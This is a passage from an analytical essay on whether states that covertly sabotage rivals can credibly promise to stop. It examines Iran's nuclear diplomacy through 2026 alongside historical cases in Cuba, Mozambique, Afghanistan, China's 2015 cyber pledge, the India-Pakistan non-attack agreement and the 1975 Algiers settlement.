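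Better protection could still have reduced Iran's need for such a promise, since a target that can stop saboteurs worries less about whether they mean to return. But by accepting American trainers, Iran would have revealed some of its defences to a government it suspected of sabotage. Under the annex, it could seek help elsewhere, because Russia and China were also parties and some projects could go through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

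### The case for pressure

A simpler explanation is that Iran made concessions because the pressure had become too painful. Obama's gentler approach in 2009 had achieved almost nothing. In 2012 the European Union embargoed Iranian oil and cut Iran off from SWIFT, the system banks use to send payment messages. Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 per cent between 2012 and 2014. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after blaming the country's troubles on how it had handled the nuclear issue. He said it was good to have centrifuges running, "provided people's lives and sustenance are also spinning". The United States had also openly prepared for air strikes and obtained a bomb that could threaten Fordow.

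An earlier episode supports this reading even better. In 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, Iran secretly cut back its work on nuclear weapons although nobody had given it a credible assurance. Pauly counts this as a failure of his theory. But Iran hedged by continuing some of the research, and it gave up far less than in 2015. So a frightened target may make a concession that it can hide and reverse. A saboteur might get a similar concession without promising anything, but it would find it hard to know whether the target had made one.

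Pauly does not deny that pressure was necessary, but he argues that it needed an assurance to work. He also argues that the softer American position on enrichment cannot account for the deal. Everyone had understood since about 2006 that Iran would keep some enrichment, yet agreement took another nine years. Rouhani's election does not fully explain the deal either, because the channel in Oman opened while Ahmadinejad was still in office.

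### The broken agreement

On 31 January 2018, Mossad agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and stole about 55,000 pages and 163 discs on Iran's past weapons programme. Netanyahu announced the theft himself in April to discredit the nuclear agreement. He also showed Iran that Israeli agents could reach some of its most sensitive files. Pauly compares the files with earlier intelligence and finds that they added detail but little new information.

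The following month President Trump withdrew from the agreement and reimposed sanctions, although his administration had earlier certified that Iran was complying. American negotiators had told the Iranians that a president who backed out would face criticism from the rest of the world. Kahl says Iran had also expected the United States to be isolated. The other governments refused to follow Trump, but the sanctions were effective anyway because he threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran. The agreement was public and involved several governments, so secrecy does not explain why it failed to restrain the United States.

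The withdrawal also provides a rough test of whether more pressure brings more concessions. Iran had conceded in 2013–15, when its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. In 2020 they fell below half a million, but this time Iran enriched more uranium, to higher levels, and restarted enrichment at Fordow. Pauly concludes that greater pressure achieved less because Iran no longer believed that concessions would end it. But the Trump administration had also issued twelve demands, covering missiles and Iran's regional policy as well as its nuclear programme. Iran may have refused because it was asked to give up more, as well as because it distrusted the promise of relief.

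### Sabotage while diplomats talked

In November 2020, the same year as the fire at Natanz, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had directed the weapons programme that Iran scaled back in 2003. Iran again blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. The Iranian parliament then passed a law requiring the government to increase enrichment.

President Biden took office in January 2021 hoping to restore the nuclear agreement. That April, days after his envoys began indirect talks with Iran in Vienna, a blackout damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Iran called it sabotage and accused Israel. The United States denied involvement, and Israel did not officially admit responsibility. Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, far above the agreement's limit of 3.67 per cent and much closer to the level needed for a bomb.

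If the accusation was correct, the United States was trying to make a deal with Iran while its ally Israel sabotaged Iran. Biden's envoys could offer to lift American sanctions, but not to keep the machines at Natanz safe unless they could speak for Israel. The United States could truthfully have denied involvement whether it had tried to prevent the attack, had known of it and let it happen, or had heard about it afterwards, so the denial did not show which of these was true.

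Yet the sabotage did not end the talks. According to Pauly, the two sides had settled most questions about inspections and sanctions by the sixth round. They were stuck on Iran's demand for a guarantee that no future US president would withdraw as Trump had. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". The talks broke off in June 2021, and later efforts did not revive the agreement.

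The open breach of 2018 therefore seems to have harmed American credibility more than the unadmitted sabotage did. However, Iran may have kept quiet about sabotage in the talks because nobody there could answer for it. If the attacks of 2020 and 2021 were meant to hold Iran back, they also had a drawback, since Iran used each as a reason to expand enrichment. But the American withdrawal had already given Iran a reason to do so, and it might have taken the same steps later anyway.

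### Open war and demands for guarantees

In June 2025 Iran's adversaries attacked it openly. According to TRT World's *Iran demands full guarantee against US attacks before resuming nuclear talks*, Israel began air strikes on military, nuclear and civilian sites on 13 June. American aircraft then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Iran knew who was responsible, but it still had to decide whether it could trust them. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said that before returning to talks, Iran needed an assurance that the United States would not attack it during them.

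Iran did not get an assurance it could rely on. TRT Haber's *İran, ABD ile müzakereye açık olduğunu yineledi* reports that in January 2026 the first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, recalled that the United States had attacked during the earlier negotiations and asked what guarantee there was that it would not do so again. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Ravid (2026) writes in *Trump to Axios* that Trump had already ordered the strikes when he said, the day before the war, that he had not made a decision. A government preparing a surprise attack has reason to lie about it, even if it plans to claim the attack as soon as it begins.

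A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June the United States launched new air strikes after Trump warned that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). A week later the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. The memorandum did not hold, which weakens the argument supporters of pressure could make from this sequence that force works. The two sides were soon exchanging strikes again, and on 28 June they agreed to halt them, an American official said in The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says Tehran ready for dialogue based on mutual respect* (2026) reports that they failed to reach a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions by the 17 August deadline.

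One of the American punishments was a blockade of Iran's ports, which began in April, was lifted during the summer talks and resumed in July, according to *Trump urges Israel to not strike Iran until new government formed* (Phillips, 2026). Iran could see when this punishment stopped and who had stopped it, which it could never do with sabotage. But it also saw how quickly the United States could resume the blockade.

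By October Araghchi was asking for "credible guarantees" against further military attacks. In Yeni Şafak's *Iran FM demands 'credible guarantees' for renewed US talks*, he says that Iran had negotiated in good faith for two years and that attacks had repeatedly followed. Iran offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route it had largely closed during the war, at first within seven days of the United States meeting its conditions and later within two. This order protected Iran, which would act only after the blockade and sanctions were lifted. Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours* relays a list of seven conditions from the Iranian researcher Mohammad Qaderi, including compensation and the withdrawal of American forces from the region. None of the seven mentions sabotage. Ending the bombing and blockade may have become more urgent, or Iran may see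 little point in asking for an end to operations that nobody admits.

Iran now faces accusations of covert attacks too. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* quotes the foreign minister's mocking complaint that the United States "even blames refrigerator breakdowns on Iranian cyberattacks". His denial is no better as evidence than Israel's remarks about the fire at Natanz. But if Iran promised to stop such attacks, the United States would have the same trouble telling a violation from an ordinary malfunction. Iran also makes open threats. Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) reports a warning by Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, that Iran could attack AI data centres linked to American companies in the region if the United States resumed the war.

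Israel's role was again uncertain at the end of November 2026. Netanyahu, by then a caretaker prime minister, had sent the head of Mossad to Washington to press for new strikes. Trump told Ravid he had not approved any and that Israel should first form a stable government. One American official thought Netanyahu might be trying to draw Trump back into the war or win his backing for an Israeli attack. Gadi Eisenkot, who was trying to replace Netanyahu, said he would oppose any strike by the outgoing government unless it was part of a wider American operation. An Israeli official said Israel was waiting to hear from the Americans, which suggests that Washington still had considerable influence over whether Israel attacked openly.

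Iran could not safely rely on that influence. Trump might change his mind, and his statement before the February attack had been false. BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation* reports that within days he also said the United States was no longer seeking a deal with Iran, and that he would welcome a change in its leadership but was not pursuing one. An American promise to restrain Israel would be worth little if the president no longer wanted the deal it was meant to protect.

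## Covert pressure that continued after concessions

Historians cannot yet read what American and Israeli officials said in private about the sabotage in Iran, but they can read much more about three older disputes in which covert pressure on a country continued after a large concession. This pressure involved raids and support for rebels rather than tampering with a research project. But the officials often wrote down why they continued it, which a target can usually only guess.

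### Cuba after the missile crisis

In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to take its nuclear missiles out of Cuba, and in November it agreed to withdraw its Il-28 bombers. Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had been trying to overthrow covertly, had not negotiated the deal and refused to let UN inspectors into the country. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy that he was "not speaking for Fidel Castro".

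The two leaders' letters, published by the State Department, show how narrow the American promise was. On 26 October Khrushchev asked the United States to declare that it would not invade Cuba or support any forces that might intend to. The next day he asked for more, including a promise not to interfere in Cuba's internal affairs and to restrain anyone planning aggression from American soil, which would probably have covered sabotage. Kennedy's reply, *Message to Chairman Khrushchev Calling for Removal of Soviet Missiles From Cuba* (1962), addressed only the first letter. It offered "assurances against an invasion of Cuba" once the United Nations had arrangements to verify that the weapons had gone and would not return.

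Cuba refused inspections, so this condition was never met. In *The President's News Conference* (1962), on 20 November, Kennedy said that the United States would not abandon its "political, economic, and other efforts" to halt subversion from Cuba, and that these were very different from an invasion. A careful listener could have taken "other" to include a covert campaign. But Kennedy also repeated an earlier statement that his government would "neither initiate nor permit aggression in this hemisphere", which is harder to reconcile with raids launched from Florida.

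On 11 December Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy that the Soviet Union had visibly removed its weapons, while the American commitment was long-term and could not be "as clearly demonstrated". He wanted both sides to register their promises with the United Nations, and hoped the American one would outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy replied that he needed assurances too. A later American memorandum called the understanding implicit and "never formally buttoned down".

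By the following spring, officials in Washington were planning new sabotage. In April 1963 the State Department's coordinator of Cuban affairs sent a proposal to the Special Group, a small committee that supervised covert operations. It predicted a Soviet reaction of "largely propaganda and supplies", according to Cottrell (1963), in *Memorandum From the Coordinator of Cuban Affairs (Cottrell) to the Special Group*. On 5 June a CIA official reported that the Cuban government wanted a rapprochement, as a State Department list of that month's papers records. Two weeks later the administration approved a sabotage programme anyway. The National Security Archive's *Minutes of Meeting of the Special Group, 20 June 1963* (1963) refer to it as "approved yesterday". (The archive is a private research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents.)

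On 21 June officials told Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that they expected about two hit-and-run raids a month, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). Exile groups based outside the United States would carry out some of them, with every possible trace of American involvement concealed. Rusk wanted the raids to look like retaliation for Castro's own subversion in Latin America. He also mentioned that Castro had recently sounded conciliatory. But John McCone, the CIA director, thought no reconciliation would be acceptable while Soviet troops remained, Cuba was a closed society and nobody could inspect it.

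The programme was smaller than its planners had hoped. By 12 November the CIA had carried out four successful raids and recalled three others at the last minute, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14* (1963). Kennedy asked whether the sabotage was worthwhile. Rusk opposed the raids because they might lead the Soviet Union to keep its troops in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not expect them to bring Castro down but thought they kept up useful pressure.

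Castro could recognise the sabotage without seeing American documents, because an armed raid from the sea does not look like an accident. After a small attack on a Cuban naval patrol in late December 1963, he promptly blamed Lyndon Johnson, who had become president a month earlier. The public learned the details much later. The official American volume on the missile crisis and its aftermath appeared in 1997, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. The National Security Archive (2019) has since published more papers on the covert campaign, and comments that the American operations before the crisis make Soviet and Cuban fears for the island's defence look much more credible in hindsight.

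Cuba responded by improving its security, and the CIA began to lose more of the teams it sent in. The Soviet Union did not bring the missiles back, and in November 1963 it was still gradually withdrawing its soldiers. Moscow's main demand had been a promise not to invade Cuba, which the United States kept. American surveillance would also have made it risky to return the missiles secretly.

Cuba is a weak example of a broken promise, because Kennedy never promised to stop sabotage, and even his narrower pledge not to invade depended on inspections that Castro would not allow. The case does show that a coercing state can get what it demanded, keep the literal terms of its promise, and still continue a covert campaign that it regards as a separate matter.

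### Mozambique after the Nkomati Accord

South Africa's bargain with Mozambique is a much closer case, because South Africa promised to stop covert pressure on the same state that had made concessions. Mozambique, under President Samora Machel, supported the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting apartheid. South Africa supported Renamo, also known as the MNR, a rebel movement fighting Machel's government. In the Nkomati Accord, signed on 16 March 1984, Mozambique agreed to stop supporting the ANC, and South Africa agreed to stop supporting Renamo. Mozambique also expelled ANC fighters.

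Over the next year, South African officials also privately assured Mozambique that they were doing everything in their power to stop sympathisers inside South Africa from helping Renamo, according to an anti-apartheid periodical in the Marxists Internet Archive (1986). The periodical was partisan. Such an assurance would have let Pretoria blame private citizens if Mozambique found new South African supplies.

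South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, found that support for Renamo "never ceased; it simply changed its form". Craig Williamson, a former South African spy, told the commission that an official project had become a covert one. South African aircraft had dropped supplies every month in 1983. In the two months before the signing, Renamo received enough weapons to last two years.

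That stockpile made the promise much less valuable. Weapons delivered before the signing did not break the promise to stop deliveries afterwards, but they let Renamo keep fighting whatever South Africa did next. Mozambique could therefore learn little from the attacks that followed, since many would have happened even if South Africa had kept its word from the first day.

The proof came on 28 August 1985, when Zimbabwean and Mozambican troops captured Renamo's headquarters at Gorongosa, in central Mozambique. They found an airstrip and hundreds of tons of military supplies, according to Mozambique History Net's *The Conflict with Renamo, 1976-1992*. They also found a diary and notebooks that recorded dealings with the South African armed forces both before and after the accord. Mozambique History Net notes that the papers identified a South African colonel, Charles van Niekerk, as the main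 go-between.

Machel confronted South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, with the diary when they met in Maputo in September. Botha admitted violations but described them as "technical and aimed at promoting talks" between Machel and the rebels, according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Renamo's spokesman in Lisbon continued to deny everything and called Botha "a big liar". Mozambique History Net's *Dossier MZ-0007, part 9* reports that the following month General Constand Viljoen, the head of South Africa's armed forces, more or less admitted on television that his forces had followed government orders in breaking the agreement.

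Mozambique had suspected as much for months but had spoken carefully. In January 1985 the weekly magazine *Tempo* wrote of violations from the territory of South Africa and other neighbours, without accusing the South African government itself. Mozambique had made concessions for the accord and may not have wanted to be the first to say it had failed. Once the Mozambican government had the papers, it published extracts. British diplomats in Maputo reported on the extracts to London, according to a catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *South Africa-Mozambique*.

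Proof of the breach embarrassed South Africa but did not stop the war. Renamo recaptured its base within months, and the conflict lasted until 1992. Machel could now show that South Africa had lied to him, yet he had few ways to punish it. He could have allowed the ANC's fighters to return, but that would have invited the open attacks he had signed the accord to escape.

### Afghanistan after the Geneva Accords

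On 14 April 1988 Afghanistan and Pakistan signed the Geneva Accords, with the United States and the Soviet Union as guarantors. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its roughly 115,000 troops from Afghanistan within a year, and Pakistan promised not to interfere there. For most of the decade Pakistan had been the main route by which American weapons reached the mujahideen, the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. Kurlander notes in an essay on the settlement that the accords contained nothing about weapons and no plan for a new Afghan government.

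The withdrawal was a real concession, but it did not depend on the accords. In February the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced that the troops would leave whether or not there was an agreement, according to Dawn's *A leaf from history*. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that a Soviet negotiator told his American counterparts this would happen "under any circumstances". A target that has already decided to give way has little bargaining power left to obtain a promise.

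The United States did not promise to stop sending weapons. Reagan had told Gorbachev in 1985 that he wanted "the mutual withdrawal of all outside forces", but by 1988 his government insisted on continuing to arm the rebels. When Secretary of State George Shultz seemed to accept mutual restraint, Reagan's national security adviser, Colin Powell, corrected him. The National Security Archive (2019) traces this change through declassified papers.

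At one meeting before the signing, both sides agreed that the Geneva text did not prevent anyone from arming a legitimate government, but disagreed about whether the Soviet-backed government in Kabul was legitimate, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Reagan administration answered with "symmetry", meaning that American supplies to the rebels would not end until Soviet aid to Kabul did. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) describes this as a vague understanding that helped persuade Pakistan to sign. At the signing, Shultz explicitly told reporters that the United States would not stop supplying weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Nations Sign Afghan Pact on Soviet Pullout* (1988).

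Pakistan's position was more awkward, because it had signed a promise of non-interference and the weapons still had to pass through its territory. Shultz later recalled that Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, told Reagan this was no obstacle, since "Muslims have the right to lie in a good cause". Zia's ambitions in Afghanistan are enough to explain the lie, though Ibrahim's polemical article *Muslims Have the Right to Lie in a Good Cause* quotes the remark as evidence about Islamic doctrine.

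The arms kept flowing. Shultz had publicly announced the American part of the arrangement, so a Pakistani denial could hardly have deceived Moscow. The Soviet Union still completed its withdrawal from Afghanistan in February 1989, without the demilitarisation or national reconciliation it had wanted. It may have signed mainly because an international agreement made its exit more dignified, in which case it got some benefit from a promise it had little reason to believe.

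### Why the pressure continued

In two of the three cases, the coercer wanted something that the concession did not provide. Desmond FitzGerald of the CIA, who managed the American sabotage programme of June 1963, wrote in *Letter From the Chief of the Western Hemisphere Division* that the programme rested on the view that it was in the national interest "to get rid of Castro". The Lyndon B. Johnson Library's *Memorandum for Discussion of Covert Program Against Cuba* gives the same aim in April 1964. Removing the missiles had not advanced that aim. In Afghanistan, Washington mainly wanted the Soviet army out, but Zia also wanted a thoroughly pro-Pakistan government in Kabul, according to MERIP.

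South Africa's aims are harder to establish. Botha's remark about promoting talks suggests that his government wanted Machel to negotiate with Renamo, which was different from expelling the ANC. But Botha was excusing a breach he had just had to admit, so his explanation may not be the real one.

Pauly advises coercers to separate their demands, and the Americans did so quite effectively over Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade in exchange for the removal of the Soviet missiles, and left the dispute with Castro unresolved. Moscow could then comply and get what Kennedy had offered. But Castro could not end the sabotage with any concession short of giving up power. Separating demands reassures a target only if the target can accept the demand tied to the punishment it wants to end.

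The records give only limited support to the idea that spies who had slipped out of control were to blame. The Special Group arranged to hear about the Cuban sabotage every two weeks, and Viljoen said that his forces were acting under orders. Governments knew in general about the operations, but some people within them wanted the pressure to continue much more than others did.

Early in 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described the division over sabotage against Cuba to Johnson in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Rusk had never liked the sabotage and McNamara thought it did very little good, but McCone, the CIA and most of the middle-level officials who worked on Cuba supported it. Bundy did not want Johnson to approve more raids "on momentum alone". He guessed that in Johnson's place he would end them, because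 they were illegal, ineffective and damaging to wider American policy.

FitzGerald's letter shows where some of the momentum for the raids came from. He assured Bundy that the CIA had no interest in prolonging programmes that policy did not require, though the manager of such a programme would be expected to say this. He also warned that his raiders, about 50 Cuban exiles, had a short "shelf life". When idle, they lost morale and the most motivated men left. Castro would have welcomed this decline because it would have made the raids harder to restart, but it also gave the force's managers a reason to ask for missions soon.

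The exile groups outside direct American control were a worse problem. If the administration decided to end sabotage, it would have to cut off their money, because the CIA could not ensure that they would refrain from raids if asked. Crimmins (1964), in *Memorandum From the Coordinator of Cuban Affairs (Crimmins)*, predicted that the groups would then look for new sponsors and might mount "one or more dramatic raids" to impress them. A sincere American decision to stop could therefore have produced a burst of attacks while Castro was looking for signs of restraint.

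In Pakistan, the disagreement was between President Zia and his prime minister, Muhammad Khan Junejo. Zia delayed signing the accords to get more out of Moscow. Dawn's *A leaf from history* reports that Junejo had replaced a foreign minister close to Zia and took the question to his cabinet in February 1988. A promise from Junejo's government had little credibility if Zia controlled the supply of weapons.

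Sometimes a coercer continues because the order to stop arrives late or nobody gives it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The city surrendered to the German commander outside it, but his order to call off the air raid reached the airfield too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of bombs. The attack on the Cuban patrol in December 1963 was a much milder example. Officials had approved it before Kennedy's death, and nobody cancelled it because it seemed to fit Johnson's first instructions. Castro reasonably took it as a message from the new president, though Johnson had not chosen to send one.

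The sabotage of Cuba had few diplomatic consequences for the United States. FitzGerald complained that keeping the raiders and their boats ready was expensive, but the Soviet Union had not threatened anything that would make Washington stop, so the programme could continue despite its poor results. In March 1964, FitzGerald wrote that a covert effort to overthrow Castro was no longer realistic. The previous November, Robert Kennedy had thought the programme useful partly because it showed people in the United States that something was being done. Officials who value a campaign for that reason may want to continue it whatever the target does.

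Bundy assumed that Castro would know about even small raids. The Americans hid their role mainly to avoid trouble with other governments, which FitzGerald called the international "noise level". They planned to send arms to one exile leader, Manuel Artime, without letting even him know where they came from. Of the coercers, South Africa had made its target the clearest promise to stop and had the strongest reason to deceive it, since it wanted Machel to keep his side of the accord.

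### The campaigns that historians miss

These cases cannot show how often coercers keep such promises. Historians know about South Africa's breach largely because soldiers captured a base where the rebels had left some of their papers. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission had a file on South African supply drops in 1983 but could find none for 1984, the year of the accord. If South Africa had honoured its promise, there would have been no incriminating diary to capture. A missing file would have attracted little attention, and historians would have struggled to prove that nothing had happened.

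This can badly distort the record. Suppose, hypothetically, that the targets of 100 covert campaigns give in, and that 70 of the campaigns then stop while 30 continue. If good evidence eventually emerges about one in three of the campaigns that continued, but only one in 35 of those that stopped, historians will know of ten broken promises and two that were kept. They will find bad faith in 83 per cent of the cases they can study, although it occurred in only 30 per cent of all cases.

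Even when the evidence survives, a pause can be hard to interpret. On 19 December 1963 Johnson postponed any sizeable operations against Cuba. According to the CIA's *Meeting with the President on Cuba at 1100 on 19 December 1963* (1963), he did so mainly to avoid embarrassing American diplomacy over an arms cache in Venezuela. By March both supporters and opponents of Castro had noticed that the raids had stopped. They could not have known that the pause had nothing to do with any promise to Khrushchev, or that officials were still debating whether to resume. The United States did eventually wind the programme down, but a historian with only that winter's papers could not have told whether the pause would last.

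Sabotaging a research project also differs from fighting a war through rebels, who have their own cause and can fight on from a stockpile after their sponsor has abandoned them. A government's own saboteurs are more likely to stop when it tells them to, so a state that sabotages a rival's project should find it easier than South Africa did to keep a promise to stop. However, rebels leave prisoners, weapons and sometimes diaries behind, so their target at least knows that it is under attack. If a state secretly resumes sabotaging a project, its rival may never obtain evidence like that captured at Gorongosa.

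## Ways to promise a stop without admitting anything

A government that denies sabotage can still promise not to commit any in future, because such a promise need not mention past acts. States have made promises like this in joint statements, treaties and border settlements. A coercer could also signal that it will stop by pausing the sabotage, giving up its access or repairing the damage. These methods differ in how much they reveal about who was responsible and how much the target can check.

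### A mutual pledge

In September 2015 the United States was considering sanctions against China over the hacking of American companies. Xi Jinping, China's president, denied any part in it, saying that his government "does not engage in theft of commercial secrets in any form" (Fortune, *On Eve of U.S. Visit, Xi Says Market Woes Won't Stop Reforms*, 2015). Three days later, in Washington, he and President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

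*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The American Presidency Project, 2015) shows how the two leaders avoided the question of guilt. Obama said that the United States did not steal commercial secrets either, so each side was promising not to do something it already denied doing. They had not discussed specific cases. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he completely understood, because he could not answer for every American.

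Xi promised to stop thefts that he denied China had ever committed, much as a state that denied its sabotage would have to do. The cases differ because theft is not sabotage and China was not using it to coerce anyone. The United States was the one applying pressure. The two governments also agreed to hold talks twice a year to review how well each answered the other's requests for information about malicious hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Washington could therefore complain about new thefts without first getting China to admit the old ones. Obama kept the threat of sanctions in reserve and said the question now was whether actions would follow the words.

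At first China seemed to keep its pledge. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen by 90 per cent in two years. It had documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers quoted in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) also said China appeared to be complying.

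However, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes only a small part of the decline to the pledge. The company had identified 262 break-ins by 72 suspected Chinese groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States, and the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye offered three other explanations. Xi was centralizing the armed forces' hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. Public reports, including one of FireEye's own in 2013, had exposed Chinese operations in detail. The American government had also begun to punish those operations, starting with the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. The timing of that indictment fits the start of the decline much better than the timing of the pledge does, although the same pressure may have produced both the pledge and the decline.

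The figures may also exaggerate the decline. FireEye could see only some intrusions, mainly those on its customers' networks. Investigators sometimes find an intrusion long after it begins, so a count published in June 2016 probably missed some that were under way in May. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) raised the possibility that Chinese hackers had become better at avoiding detection. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told the magazine she was no longer seeing data theft on the same scale, but it was difficult to know whether the remaining intruders worked for the state or what their motives were.

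Motive mattered because the pledge banned theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying. FireEye often saw hackers show interest in technology, such as navigation, that could help an army or a company. An American official who found such an intruder could not tell whether China had broken the pledge without knowing what happened to the data afterwards.

In December 2018 the United States accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment. The Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking firms that store and manage other companies' data, and through them reaching clients in at least a dozen countries. According to the indictment, they belonged to a group known as APT10 and acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, the text of his speech, Rosenstein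 said that the alleged activity violated the commitment and that China might not intend to live up to its promises. These were charges, not court findings. According to SecurityWeek, Britain also accused China of breaking a similar promise it had made to Britain in 2015.

The pledge therefore let China promise restraint without revealing anything about its past. For the same reason, it was weak evidence of a change, since a state that meant to keep stealing trade secrets could have signed it as readily as one that had never stolen any. Its main use came later, when the United States and Britain could accuse China of breaking a promise as well as of stealing. That makes the consequences of cheating slightly worse, but only if someone catches the cheat. A mutual pledge not to damage each other's laboratories would have the same strengths and weaknesses, except that stolen data may turn up in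 a competitor's product, while a broken machine may leave no evidence that anyone broke it.

### Bans that cover indirect action

A pledge is easier to evade if it covers only what a government does itself. India and Pakistan addressed this in an agreement signed in Islamabad on 31 December 1988, when neither had openly declared itself a nuclear-armed state. In FAS's text of the *Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack Against Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (1988), each country promises to refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly, any action" aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The wording is broad enough to cover an air raid, a saboteur or help to a third country, and neither government had to say whether it had ever planned any of these.

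Every 1 January, India and Pakistan exchange lists of the installations that the agreement protects. ABP Live's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List For 35th Straight Year* reports that they have done so every year since 1992, including during periods of military tension. The lists make it hard for an attacker to claim that it did not know what a listed building was. But a state has to reveal a site's location to get protection for it, so it may prefer to leave a secret project off the list, even though the people working there may be the ones who most fear sabotage.

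Exchanging lists also doesn't prove that the two governments are keeping their promise not to attack. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a study based on declassified documents and interviews, finds that both countries have consistently complied in peace and in conflict. This is encouraging, but the agreement may have recorded a restraint that already existed, since neither state may have had much wish to attack the other's reactors, given the danger of retaliation and radioactive fallout.

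There was speculation that India had struck Kirana Hills, a site linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme, during Operation Sindoor, its military campaign of May 2025. General Anil Chauhan, a former head of India's armed forces, later denied that India had targeted the site, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). He said that a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives, may have hit it by mistake after failing to find a radar near Sargodha. The agreement bans actions *aimed at* causing damage, so such an accident would not break it. A saboteur could also claim an accident, and the target would again have to judge whether the damage was intended. Even so, the two governments exchanged their lists as usual in January 2026.

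The United States made Iran a one-sided promise in 1981, as part of the settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. It pledged that "it is and from now on will be" American policy not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily. The wording covers the present and the future but not the past. Iranians remembered that the CIA had helped overthrow their prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953, but the United States neither admitted nor denied this in the pledge.

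This promise was much broader than the Indian and Pakistani one, and vaguer. It did not define an internal affair, list protected sites or provide for inspections. If the experts who attribute Stuxnet partly to the United States are right, Iran could say that the virus broke the pledge, and Washington could reply that a nuclear programme under international scrutiny is not a purely internal affair. The 2015 nuclear agreement offered Iran training against sabotage but did not specifically ban it. It is easier to judge whether a state has kept a promise about named buildings. Such a promise is probably also easier for a coercer to give, because it does not limit what the coercer does elsewhere in the rivalry.

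### Closing the only supply route

In March 1975 Iran ended its covert support for a Kurdish rebellion in northern Iraq so abruptly that the halt was unmistakable. It had backed the rebels, led by Mustafa Barzani, for several years to put pressure on the Iraqi government. The United States had secretly joined in from 1972 at the request of Iran's ruler, Mohammad Reza Shah Pahlavi. At a summit in Algiers, the Shah and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, settled their countries' border dispute. Iraq accepted Iran's long-standing demand for a boundary down the middle of the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway between them. Both countries promised to control the frontier strictly and stop subversive infiltration from either side.

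A state can promise to police a border without saying who has been smuggling weapons across it. The Shah's support for the Kurds was hardly a secret by then, but the agreement did not require him to describe it. Nor did it need to mention the American role. Washington had been working through Iran, so American support ended when Iran closed the border, without Washington promising Baghdad anything.

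Iraq could see that Iran had withdrawn its support because Barzani's forces could no longer keep up the war. They were fighting in mountains next to Iran, depended on that single route for supplies and heavy weapons, and had hostile or unhelpful governments on their other borders. Mozambique had no such evidence that South Africa was keeping its promise, because Renamo could fight on from its stockpile. The promise at Algiers was both believable and brutal largely because the rebels had no other source of supplies.

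The Kurds had no part in the settlement. Iraqi forces attacked the Kurds as soon as Iran abandoned them, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks. Fighters surrendered or fled, tens of thousands of civilians crossed into Iran, and Iraq later cleared Kurdish villages near the border. Barzani appealed to Washington for help and got none. A congressional committee chaired by Otis Pike later concluded that the United States and the Shah had wanted the Kurds to fight hard enough to drain Iraq's resources, but had never wanted them to win.

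The settlement did not protect Iran for long either. Saddam renounced it in September 1980 and invaded. The loss of the Kurdish rebels was not the only reason he dared to, because Iran's revolution had weakened its army and alarmed its neighbours. But Iran could not quickly rebuild the means of pressure it had given up, while Iraq could withdraw its concession simply by announcing that it had done so.

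Few saboteurs of a research project depend on a route as visible as a mountain border. The nearest equivalent might be a spare part that the target can buy from only one country. If that country had been supplying faulty parts, it could allow inspections at its factories as a general quality measure, and the target could see the faults disappear, though this would also hint at where the faults had come from. If the saboteur has several routes, closing one is much weaker evidence that the sabotage has stopped.

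### Messages through go-betweens

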